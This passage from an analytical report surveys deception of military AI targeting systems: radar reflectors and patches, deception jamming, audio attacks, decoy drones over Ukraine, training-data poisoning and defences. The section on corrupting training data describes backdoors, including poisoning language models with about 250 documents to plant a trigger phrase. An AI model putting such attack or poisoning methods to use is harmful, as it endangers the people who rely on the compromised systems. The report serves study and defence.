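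The simplest device for this is a corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles. A radar pulse that enters it bounces off the plates and returns toward its source. According to RAND, even a small reflector can give an echo as strong as that of an object with thousands of times its area.

RAND tested reflectors only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify vehicles in MSTAR images set into larger radar scenes, then calculated a reflector's echo and added it to the images.

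| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

They conclude that using reflectors to hide is a poor tactic. Retraining the classifier removes the benefit, and an observer can infer from a cluster of bright points that something man-made is there and may be worth checking with a camera.

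The recovery to 56 per cent is impressive, but the retrained detector was tested on vehicles that all had one reflector in the same place. A deceiver could vary the number and position of reflectors. The observer also has to discover the tactic before retraining against it, and RAND notes that attacks which cause false negatives are hard to notice.

A corner reflector returns far less energy when it faces away from the radar, so earlier attacks assumed that the deceiver knew where the radar would be. *SAIPAS*, a later simulation study, drops that assumption. It models how each reflector's echo changes with direction, applies the same processing used to form a real SAR image, and searches for an arrangement that works over many viewing angles. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the simulated attack succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time.

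That is a high rate for a deceiver who doesn't know the radar's viewing angle. But the attack only changes the label a classifier gives a vehicle and doesn't make the vehicle disappear. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated such attacks physically, although the literature calls them "physical adversarial attacks". In a flight test, the attack would have to work despite uneven ground, reflectors that settle or shift, and a radar that differs from the model.

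### Making a target darker

Reflectors can only add bright points. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tried to weaken a ship's echo instead. They subtracted an optimised pattern from the brightness of each ship in digital images. The detector's mean average precision, scored more leniently than RAND's, fell from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

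The next-best attack the researchers tried reduced the score only to 64 per cent, but the comparison favours their method because they used the correct labels to place their pattern on the ships and put the rival patterns at random places in the image. The attack also raised the number of false alarms from about one in every 23 images to one per image, which would be a drawback for a fleet trying to pass unnoticed.

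They suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect by transmitting a signal that combines with the ship's echo. The physics makes this demanding. To cancel an echo, the jammer has to add a wave of equal strength whose peaks arrive with the echo's troughs. If the timing is off by an angle φ, where 360 degrees is one full wave, what remains has a strength of

2 sin(φ/2)

relative to the original echo. With perfect timing nothing remains. At 60 degrees the remainder is as strong as the original, and beyond that the jammer makes the ship brighter. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, 60 degrees corresponds to an error of 5 millimetres in the length of the signal's path, and the ship is moving on the waves. Partial dimming would be more forgiving, but the researchers have not tried any of this with a transmitter.

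### Classifiers that look at the ground

A deceiver may find it easier to mislead a classifier by altering the background than by altering the target. Heat maps in *SRAW-Attack* show that the ground around a vehicle in a SAR image influences the classifier more than the vehicle itself does. SAR images contain little detail and the datasets are small, so a network can learn to rely on the ground, for example by treating bare earth as evidence of a tank.

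The attack exploits this by shifting parts of the image slightly, allowing larger shifts in the background than in the vehicle. With full access to eight classifiers trained on MSTAR, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent for the basic one-step method. The researchers concede that these shifts would be hard to produce physically.

RAND cites papers in which classifiers identify more than 99 per cent of MSTAR radar images correctly, but some of that accuracy may come from the ground in the images rather than the vehicles. If so, a deceiver might cause errors without any optimisation, just by parking vehicles on unfamiliar terrain, but could not choose which errors.

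### False echoes

Deception jamming can also give a radar false evidence before any classifier is involved. The deceiver receives the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back, so that the radar registers a target that isn't there or puts a real one in the wrong place. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) traces the modern form to the 1990s, when digital memories became able to store a pulse and replay an almost perfect copy.

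In slightly simplified notation, they write the signal that reaches the radar as

r(t) = Σ Aᵢ s(t − τᵢ) exp[j(2πfᵢt + φᵢ)] + noise

The radar's own pulse is s. The sum has one term for the real target and one for each false target. In every term, A is the strength of the echo, τ its delay, f its frequency shift and φ its phase. The radar calculates distance from the delay and speed from the frequency shift, so a jammer that controls the delay and frequency shift can choose a false target's apparent distance and speed. For example, an extra delay of 10 microseconds puts the false target 1.5 kilometres further away, because the radar halves the delay to account for the pulse's round trip.

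The false term has the same mathematical form as the true one, so the false echo can deceive even a perfect classifier. Some jammers also imitate the small frequency shifts caused by vibration or rotating parts, which can mislead a classifier trained to use those shifts to tell one kind of target from another.

Deception jamming can also mislead a radar that is already tracking an aircraft. In a technique called range gate pull-off, the jammer returns a copy of the radar's pulse that overlaps the aircraft's echo. It then gradually increases the delay, and the radar's tracking software follows the stronger copy away from the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the radar is no longer tracking either the copy or the aircraft.

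Noise jamming is meant to mask the real echo, but it takes a lot of power and alerts the operators to the jamming. A false echo only has to be strong enough to cross the radar's detection threshold, and the jammer can stay silent between pulses. The jammer can also create so many false targets that they clutter the display and slow the processing.

A jammer's copy of a radar pulse arrives after the original, so a false target normally appears farther away than the jammer unless the jammer can predict the next pulse. A radar can make this prediction harder by changing its waveform from pulse to pulse. Misleading SAR is particularly difficult because the false echoes must stay consistent along the whole flight path, which normally requires knowing precisely how the radar is moving. Calatrava and colleagues describe methods that reduce this requirement by using several linked receivers.

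Zhang and colleagues argue that a deceiver whose transmitter can insert false information anywhere in a SAR image has no reason to insert a subtle pattern that fools only software, since a convincing false scene would fool the analysts too. They left such transmitters to a separate study. Their finding that AI adds no practical vulnerability to SAR therefore concerns the software and is not a reason to trust the image.

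### Voices on the radio

For signals, RAND looked at software that identifies who is speaking in an intercepted conversation. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways. One was an optimised attack, devised by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, that adds noise too faint for a listener to notice. The other three required no knowledge of AI.

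| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Reduced volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude changes did more damage than the optimised attack. Reducing the sampling rate, which means keeping fewer measurements of the sound per second, did four times as much damage as the optimised attack, even though the reduction was too small for a listener to notice.

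The comparison isn't quite fair, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool speech-to-text software. It is very effective at that. RAND used it to make a recording of "we plan on retreating" that sounded normal but that the software transcribed as "continue forward". An attack optimised against speaker identification would presumably have done better in the table.

The altered audio would still have to survive transmission. When the researchers sent recordings over a radio link, the received audio was too noisy for the software to transcribe, even when the recordings were unaltered. RAND also cites a later attack on speaker identification, FAKEBOB, which worked 70 to 100 per cent of the time when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone, but notes that such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker and microphone close together.

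Crude changes are easy to detect, which the table does not show. A simple statistical analysis separated the recordings with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate from the originals, while the optimised ones were much harder to distinguish. An observer could also counter the most damaging change by training the software on recordings with many sampling rates. Crude changes are therefore probably better for a deceiver who needs a few hours of confusion, while optimised ones would suit someone who needs to remain undetected for months, if they worked over the air.

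None of this hides the transmission, so an enemy who wants to shell a command post can still locate its radio without knowing who is speaking on it. RAND did not test software that classifies radio or radar emissions.

### Hiding from far away and from close up

RAND concludes overall that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. The knowledge such attacks require is one obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they are also hard to deliver outside a computer and that cheaper methods often work better.

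The scenario is long-range surveillance, with sensors up to 250 kilometres away and people checking what the software finds. RAND estimates that a useful patch would have to be at least the size of a football field at that distance. Nothing in the newer trials contradicts this. Attacks on SAR have become more realistic, but they have still only been tested in simulation.

The conclusion is weaker at short range. Woo and Lee report large drops in a detector's confidence from heights of 40 and 60 metres, and a small drone that recognises targets on board may come that close to a vehicle before it strikes. A deceiver might only need to make the drone lose track of the vehicle in the last seconds.

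There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. An attack drone often approaches at a slant, and in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation the roof decal never worked beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. The drone also takes many pictures, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would let through one correct detection every 3.3 seconds of video. Their calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which overstates the detector's chances, because frames a fraction of a second apart look almost the same and a pattern that fools one will often fool the next.

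RAND's argument about simpler methods has held up best. Hartnett and colleagues say that an optimised patch is only interesting if it beats simpler tricks. For example, an attacker could just as well cover a stop sign with a plastic sheet. They didn't make the comparison because their patches failed anyway. Shrestha and colleagues came closer to making it. Across their full set of simulated pictures, the optimised decal succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and a plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

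The conclusion also covers only half of the deceiver's options, because RAND left the use of decoys for later work.

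## Decoys and false training data

A deceiver needs to know much less about the enemy's classifier to build a decoy than to hide from it. Hiding a vehicle usually requires designing a pattern using the classifier or a substitute model, whereas a decoy only has to reproduce the features the classifier learned to detect. The deceiver owns the real object and can measure its signature with any sensor the enemy is likely to use. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that hiders have a lasting advantage because they can model their own forces in full, while finders rely on noisy, incomplete and possibly false data.

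### What makes a decoy convincing

An inflatable launcher may look real on camera but give off no engine heat. How much this matters depends on which sensors the enemy uses, and in what order. Dolan therefore wants a decoy command post to have realistic radio traffic for the enemy's intercept units, and a realistic appearance and heat signature for the drone that follows.

Suppose the enemy checks a decoy with a radio receiver, a camera and a thermal imager, and the decoy passes these checks with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. If the checks are independent, the decoy passes all three about 24 per cent of the time. Perfecting its radio traffic and appearance would raise this only to 30 per cent. Improving its heat signature enough to pass the thermal check with probability 0.6 would raise it to 49 per cent, so the deceiver should usually work on the weakest signature first.

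A decoy's surroundings matter too, partly because classifiers can rely on them, as the radar-image tests showed. A human analyst would also be suspicious of a launcher in a muddy field with no tracks leading to it. An enemy who expects one command post and finds two will look harder at both, so Dolan's last step is to conceal the real one, for instance by making it look like another kind of unit.

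A decoy that passes every check at first may fail days later because it has been inactive. Suppose an observer's first look leaves a 25 per cent chance that an object is a real launcher, and that real launchers move on half of all nights while decoys never move. A real launcher would stay put for four nights only one time in 16, so after four nights without movement the chance that the object is real drops to about 2 per cent. Some manufacturers have begun to add movement. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) mentions a Chinese company that advertises full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

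### Generated signatures

Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a generative adversarial network could produce realistic signatures of military targets. Such a network consists of two models that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a fake example. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an example is genuine. In the standard version, training looks for

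min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a genuine example and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator adjusts its parameters to raise the total by giving genuine examples high probabilities and fakes low ones. The generator adjusts its parameters to lower the total by making fakes that the discriminator rates as genuine. If the fakes become perfect, the discriminator can do no better than give every example a probability of 0.5.

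This method is best known for producing photographs of people who don't exist. A generator trained on a headquarters' radio traffic could produce new traffic that varies as the real traffic does, whereas the enemy may notice the repetition in a decoy that replays one recording. But the discriminator only approximates the enemy's system, so the fakes may fail against a system that uses different clues. The signature also has to reach the enemy's sensor. A transmitter can send out a generated radio signal more or less directly, but somebody has to build a physical decoy to match a generated picture of a launcher.

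Geist and Blumenthal also imagine planners using generated nonsense, arranging decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment into scenes that neither software nor analysts could interpret. This would be an extreme form of ambiguity-increasing deception.

These were proposals, and public evidence of military use is lacking. The best-known decoys in Ukraine rely on reflectors, foam and wood. After serving at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, Édouard Maurin founded a company that develops decoys. His *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) describes the company's products as firmware and state machines, which are programs that switch between a set list of behaviours. They can imitate a unit's signature over time without a generative model.

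### Ten launchers and thirty decoys

In the earlier example of tanks and decoys, the observer raised the alarm threshold. The observer can instead retrain the classifier. Suppose an area holds 10 real launchers and 30 decoys, and the classifier flags each real launcher with probability 0.9 and each decoy with probability 0.6. On average it flags 9 real launchers and 18 decoys, so one in three flagged objects is a real launcher.

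The observer then adds confirmed pictures of decoys to the training data. If retraining cuts the rate at which the classifier flags decoys to 0.1 and leaves the rate for launchers unchanged, it flags 3 decoys, and 9 of its 12 flags are on launchers. The prior odds that an object in this area is a launcher are 1 to 3. A flag multiplied those odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 before retraining, giving 1 to 2, and multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9 afterwards, giving 3 to 1.

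The effect on the battle depends on how many missiles the observer has. Suppose it has 12, and each destroys whatever it is fired at. Before retraining, the observer picks 12 of the 27 flags at random and destroys 4 launchers on average. After retraining, it destroys 9 with the same number of missiles. An observer with 27 missiles would have destroyed 9 launchers in either case, and the decoys would only have made it waste missiles.

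For the money alone, a decoy pays for itself on average if

p × c > d

where p is the probability that the observer fires at it, c is the price of the missile and d is the price of the decoy. When p is 0.6, the missile has to cost more than about 1.7 times as much as the decoy. When p is 0.1, it has to cost more than 10 times as much. Plenty of missiles do, so a cheap decoy can be worth building even after the enemy has mostly learned to recognise it.

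Maurin expects something like this pattern in practice. A new false signature may work during a "window of first exposure", but a system that trains on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. The deceiver can then change the decoys or exploit what the classifier has learned. If the 10 real launchers were made to look like the rejected decoys, the classifier in the example would flag only about 1 of them.

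### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia has flown enough unarmed decoys among its attack drones that some of this arithmetic can be done with real figures. The attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. *Operation False Target* (Associated Press, 2024), citing an anonymous source familiar with Russian drone production, traces the decoy plan to late 2022. According to the source, a factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day by late 2024.

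The main decoys are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses a radar's pulse and reflects it back, so a small drone's echo resembles a Shahed's. Ukrainian military intelligence describes the Parodiya as smaller and cheaper than the Geran, with no warhead, and Russia was still using it in May 2026, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) reports.

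Almost all the published counts come from Ukrainian officials. For one record raid in July 2025, Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (2025) gives the total, and Censor.NET's *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025) gives the number of Shaheds. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles monthly figures for 2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* covers April 2026.

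| Period | Drones launched | Armed | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 9 July 2025 | 728 | just over 300 | about 58% |
| October to December 2025 | 15,876 | 9,483 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 34% |

Anokhin counts 54,538 drones in 2025, about 59 per cent of them armed. But officials began publishing the number of armed drones only in September, and the estimates for earlier months all assume the same 59 per cent, so they can't show whether the share of armed drones changed. They also seem inconsistent with a Ukrainian official's remark in July 2025 that decoys usually made up more than half of a raid.

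Ukraine's defenders know that many of the drones are decoys, but for most of this period they have fired at them anyway because they could not tell which drones were armed. Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, told Associated Press in 2024 that each one was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude.

Firing at every drone can be the right decision. If 60 per cent of the drones are armed and every shot hits, an interceptor is worth using when the damage from an armed drone would exceed the interceptor's price divided by 0.6. For a $500,000 missile, the damage must exceed about $830,000, which is plausible for a power station or a block of flats.

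### The cost exchange

According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A $500,000 missile therefore costs more than 50 times as much as the decoy it destroys. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000 in 2024. At these prices, a raid of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys would cost less than $3.4 million, and the decoys would account for less than 12 per cent of the total.

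Ukraine has since begun shooting down some decoys with interceptors that cost less than the decoys do. The Sting, an interceptor drone, costs $2,500 by Maurin's figures, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Even when a decoy costs more than the interceptor, it can still occupy a crew and use up the interceptor.

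Decoys can also gather information. Associated Press describes one with a live camera that transmitted the positions of Ukraine's air defences before it came down. An expert in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* says that large numbers of drones help Russia find radar stations, missile systems and the mobile teams that shoot drones down.

It is harder to show that decoys help armed drones get through, because on the face of it armed drones did worst in the raids with the most decoys. In December 2025, 29 per cent of the armed drones launched scored hits. On the night of 26 December, when Russia sent 519 drones, 300 of them armed, the figure was 8 per cent. In some raids of 100 to 200 drones, which tend to contain fewer decoys, it reached 70 to 80 per cent.

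But the big raids often went deep into Ukraine, while drones aimed at places near the front or the border had less far to fly. The big raids usually came with missiles, and Anokhin thinks the raids' more important purpose was to exhaust the air defences before those missiles arrived. A fair test would compare raids of similar depth with and without decoys, and count what the missiles hit.

Russia has also turned a decoy into a weapon. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) describes the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine's General Staff now lists the Gerbera alongside the Shahed as an attack drone in the weekly count carried by the Centre for Investigative Journalism, a Ukrainian news site. A defender who can tell the two apart may therefore no longer be able to ignore the Gerbera.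 Similarly, Russia has fitted dummy air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. These dummies can frighten aircrews because a few Shaheds have carried real missiles.

The spread of jet-powered attack drones may make the old decoys less effective. Russia launched about 350 of these drones in June 2026, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October, and some reach 600 kilometres an hour. Radar measures speed, so a slow, propeller-driven decoy could not pass for a jet-powered drone, though it could still pass for one of the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia continues to use in large numbers.

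### Fooling people and fooling classifiers

None of this shows that a decoy fooled a machine-learning classifier. Ihnat was describing radar operators with too little data to tell two drones apart, and better software can't recover a difference that the radar doesn't record. Other sensors might record it, and a specialist quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, says that machine learning could eventually separate decoys from armed drones by their size, engine sound and flight pattern. If defenders introduce such classifiers widely, raids will test whether decoys can fool them.

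Maurin's best example also involves deceiving people. In January 2025, when Ukrainian commanders didn't know who held a trench near Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in it and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner, and the Ukrainians learned that the Russians had taken it. Maurin argues that decoys should now target the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, but he writes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is somewhat more credible because he has a commercial reason to claim more.

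The nearest thing to public evidence is a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, which Singer and Graham describe. Red Force's commander set out decoy guns and false signatures of units and troops. Blue Force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on what appeared to be Red's artillery and revealed where its own guns were. When Blue began to move them, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Dolan recommends the same sequence to American battalions, with counter-fire radar ready to track any gun that fires at a false post.

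The term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify what the software did. A classifier may have labelled the decoys as guns, or officers may have chosen them from a longer list of possible targets. The explanation comes from the winning commander, and there are no figures for what share of the real guns and of the decoys the software flagged. An outsider would need those two rates, like the 0.9 and 0.6 in the launcher example, to judge whether the decoys fooled the classifier. China also has reason to publicise such an exercise, since it trains its forces to treat enemy AI as a target.

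### Misleading examples in peacetime

Retraining helps the observer only if the new examples are accurate, and a deceiver may be able to influence them years before a war. *Operations in deception* (Simpson, 2020) describes how Australia might do this to an enemy whose software combines all its sensor data and predicts what Australian forces will do next. No data exists for a future war, so the enemy's engineers will have to simulate much of their training data using their intelligence agencies' beliefs about Australia. If Australia misleads those agencies, the engineers will build the false beliefs into the training data.

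A deceiver can mislead an enemy's classifier through its training data without falsifying any of it. Suppose an army puts a conspicuous cover on its launchers whenever satellites are overhead. In the enemy's pictures, 95 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other trucks have the cover, so a classifier may learn to treat it as strong evidence of a launcher, multiplying the odds by 19. When war comes, the army moves the covers from its launchers to decoys. The training pictures and labels were accurate, but they no longer represent how the army uses the covers.

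The army would need years of discipline to keep this up, and a few good pictures of an uncovered launcher could ruin the deception. Simpson expects any such advantage to be short-lived, because a system that keeps learning will adjust once fighting provides real data. The aim is to make the system err at the start of the fighting, when surprise matters most.

A deceiver can gradually teach a system that keeps learning to treat unusual activity as normal. Simpson's example is a detector that treats a sudden rise in air transport flights as a sign of an attack. Suppose there are usually 20 flights a day, and the alarm goes off when flights go more than 30 per cent above the past month's average, so above 26. If the deceiver flies 25 a day for a month, the alarm level rises to 32.5. Another month at 32 a day raises it to 41.6, and the deceiver can then fly 40 a day, twice the original number,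 without causing an alarm.

The German jamming before the escape from Brest affected British radar operators in much the same way. A detector that always compared flights with the original 20 would have raised the alarm in the second month, but it would also keep raising false alarms if the air force had simply grown.

### How much data an attacker has to corrupt

An attacker with access to the enemy's training data can plant false examples directly. The number needed depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose a training set includes 100,000 pictures of tanks, and an attacker changes the labels on 250 of them (0.25%) to "truck". If those 250 are ordinary pictures, the false labels will make little difference. But if they are the only pictures of tanks with a certain odd marking, the classifier can learn that marked tanks are trucks while still classifying every other tank correctly. Tests on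 ordinary pictures won't reveal this fault, which researchers call a backdoor.

In experiments, backdoors have required very little poisoned data. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), trained models of the same type as CLIP on 3 million captioned pictures, and poisoning 300 of them, or 0.01 per cent, was enough to create a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), taught language models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text. So, at least for simple backdoors, an attack's success may depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share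 of the training data.

A military dataset may contain only a few thousand thermal images, and analysts may have checked each one, so slipping in 250 false ones would be difficult. Developers who start from an open pretrained model face a different risk, because anyone can publish pictures on the web that may end up in such a model's training data. The deceiver would still have to put the marking on real tanks and make it visible to the enemy's sensor, and most of the printed patterns in the previous section failed at that step.

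*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the growing use of AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. It notes that the US military has used its Maven Smart System in targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support their decisions. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

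The argument is strongest for systems that take in data an enemy can reach. A classifier that learns only from its own army's radar recordings is hard to corrupt except by staging what the radar records. A system that also reads news reports, ship positions and commercial satellite pictures gives an enemy many more ways to corrupt it. Bresnick and Probasco also warn of potentially profound consequences for civilian uses of data. Port authorities and rescue services, for example, use the same ship position reports as navies, so falsifying them to mislead a targeting system could mislead those civilian users too.

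The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* adds that poisoning is attractive to states because it happens long before anyone uses the system. Some Americans want to adopt the method. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) calls for covert operations against the training data of enemy military AI and argues that they could be lawful in peacetime. It is not publicly known whether anyone has poisoned a targeting system's training data. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoned data in its own systems.

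A deceiver would also have trouble finding out whether false training data had worked. Enemy fire on a decoy at least shows that somebody believed in it, but planted training examples produce no such sign. The enemy's engineers may have discarded the examples or replaced the whole model, so the deceiver would have to plan an operation around an error that might no longer exist. Simpson sees a possible gain even if the enemy finds and repairs the corruption, because a single success might leave enemy commanders unwilling to trust their system again.

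## How targeting systems are defended against deception

Commanders who stop trusting their targeting software lose the speed they adopted it for, so the observer has good reason to strengthen the software before a deceiver finds its faults. The observer can make the classifier harder to fool, or check its output against other video frames, other sensors or a human reviewer's judgement.

### Training on deceptive examples

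Adversarial training teaches a classifier with images altered to fool it. At each step, the training program attacks the current version of the classifier, then adjusts the parameters so that the altered images get the right labels. In the notation used earlier for attacks, the engineers look for

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the engineers' answer to it.

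The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones, a comparison that papers on such classifiers rarely make. The table gives averages for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

| Image collection | Accuracy on ordinary images | Loss compared with ordinary training | Accuracy under attack | Share of attacked inputs at which training pays |
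|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 7.6 points | 53% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 73% | 8.5 points | 47% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 67% | 17.5 points | 32% | 35% |

The last column assumes that an ordinary classifier gets nothing right under attack. Adversarial training then gains 53.4 points on each attacked CIFAR-10 image and loses 7.6 on each ordinary one. It raises overall accuracy once attacks make up more than 7.6/(7.6 + 53.4), or 12 per cent, of the inputs. (For about half of the models, Bunzel had to estimate the loss from a similar network. Exact matches alone give 14 points for CIFAR-100.)

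A surveillance system that checks thousands of ordinary trucks for every vehicle with an optimised pattern would be far below that share. The ordinary classifier would also keep some of its accuracy against a deceiver who has only a stand-in model, which makes the training even less worthwhile. But some mistakes do more harm than others, and a deceiver will probably put the pattern on a missile launcher before a supply truck.

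Better methods reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers models that work out where a photograph was taken, which can help a drone to navigate. Its method let two such models place 47 and 55 per cent of attacked photographs correctly, while lowering their ordinary accuracy by less than 5 points. Standard adversarial training did better on attacked photographs, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 14 points. *LipSSD* (2026) limits how much a detector's output can change when its input changes slightly. A single training setting controls the limit, and tightening it raises accuracy on attacked images but lowers it on ordinary ones.

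Adversarial training can also increase the computation a system needs to run. *ARMOR* (2026), which deals with target recognition in radar images, points out that this training often requires larger networks. A small drone has little power to spare for them.

Training a classifier on altered inputs protects it mainly against the kinds and sizes of change used in training. It does little against a good decoy, which a classifier can learn to reject only from confirmed examples of decoys.

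### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A patch makes large changes to a small area of an image, so defences that assume only small changes to each pixel offer little protection. Many defences instead try to find the patch and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences, most of which work this way, against 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, patches meant to hide people cut the detectors' average precision to 31 per cent. The three best defences raised it to about 76 per cent.

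One of those three, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for video. The best, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds, or about 14 images a second. Patches that look like natural pictures evaded most of the defences, but they impaired the detectors much less, leaving average precision above 70 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues think defences perform poorly against natural-looking patches because these differ from the patches the defences were trained on. Retraining on a more varied collection helped some defences more than others. Against a design left out of that collection, one defence improved from 4 to 71 per cent and another only from 18 to 22 per cent.

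Blanking out suspicious areas can also hide a target, such as a soldier. *PAD* (2024) reports that the method cut the success rate of printed patches to 2.27 per cent on a public set of photographs. But when Zheng and colleagues printed patches and photographed people with them, PAD tended to mistake the people for patches.

An attacker who knows the defence can design a patch to defeat both it and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks substantially defeated several defences. PAD resisted them well because it uses a large, complex model that makes an attack hard to calculate, but a more patient attacker may succeed. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that patches up to a set number and size cannot beat them, but a deceiver can use more patches or larger ones. In a test with one patch, the two certified defences also scored lower than NutNet on one detector,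 at about 69 per cent against 87.

A more general check measures how far an input lies from the training examples and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose the check flags 90 per cent of deceptive images and 2 per cent of ordinary ones. If 10 of 10,000 images are deceptive, it flags 9 of those and about 200 others, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct. Discarding the flagged images would be worse than having no check, because a deceiver could then hide a vehicle by making it look odd.

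Another check compares the outputs of two models that do different jobs on the same image, such as detecting objects and outlining them, and treats disagreement as a warning. The check fails if the deceiver fools both models.

Radar engineers test for false echoes in a similar way. They calculate a statistic from the received signal and declare jamming if it exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. Calatrava and colleagues report that these tests do worse when the jamming is strong compared with the real echo, and that most require good knowledge of the signals' statistics. Machine-learning versions avoid that requirement but need a lot of training data, and can overfit to the simulation that supplied the data.

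### Changing the model or its inputs

An observer can prepare for the theft of a classifier's parameters by keeping spare models, which RAND calls shelving. The observer splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. If it learns that the deployed model has been stolen, it discards that model and deploys another, so the deceiver's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box one.

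Shelving means that each model learns from less data. Zhang and colleagues found that, under a black-box attack, a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept 18 per cent accuracy, while models trained on a third of the data kept 10 to 12 per cent. Shelving made the classifier easier to fool even if nobody had stolen anything, and they suggest it only where theft is very likely. The defence also requires the observer to find out about the theft.

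An observer can make a deceiver's stand-in model less useful by shuffling the pixels of every image into the same secret order and training the classifier on the shuffled images. A deceiver who doesn't know the order can't train a good stand-in, even with the same pictures. RAND found that this made attacks much less effective but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent, because convolutional networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys. Any drone that uses this defence must also carry the secret order, which an enemy may recover. Shuffling doesn't protect against a convincing decoy, because the decoy's pixels match a real launcher's before and after the shuffle.

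RAND suggests a less drastic change: enlarging or shrinking each image and running models suited to the different sizes. A patch that works at one size should fail at another, and disagreement between the models can prompt a person to look. This argument is weaker now that Yan and colleagues have designed clothing patterns to work at several apparent sizes.

Radars can randomise the signals they send rather than the ones they receive. Suppose a radar sends 64 pulses, each starting at a random point in its wave cycle, and corrects for those starting points when it adds the echoes together. The true echoes line up and add to 64 times the strength of one echo. If a jammer replays the previous pulse each time, its copies have the wrong starting points, so they partly cancel and typically add up to only √64 = 8 times the strength of one copy. To match the real target, each copy would have to be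 eight times as strong as a real echo.

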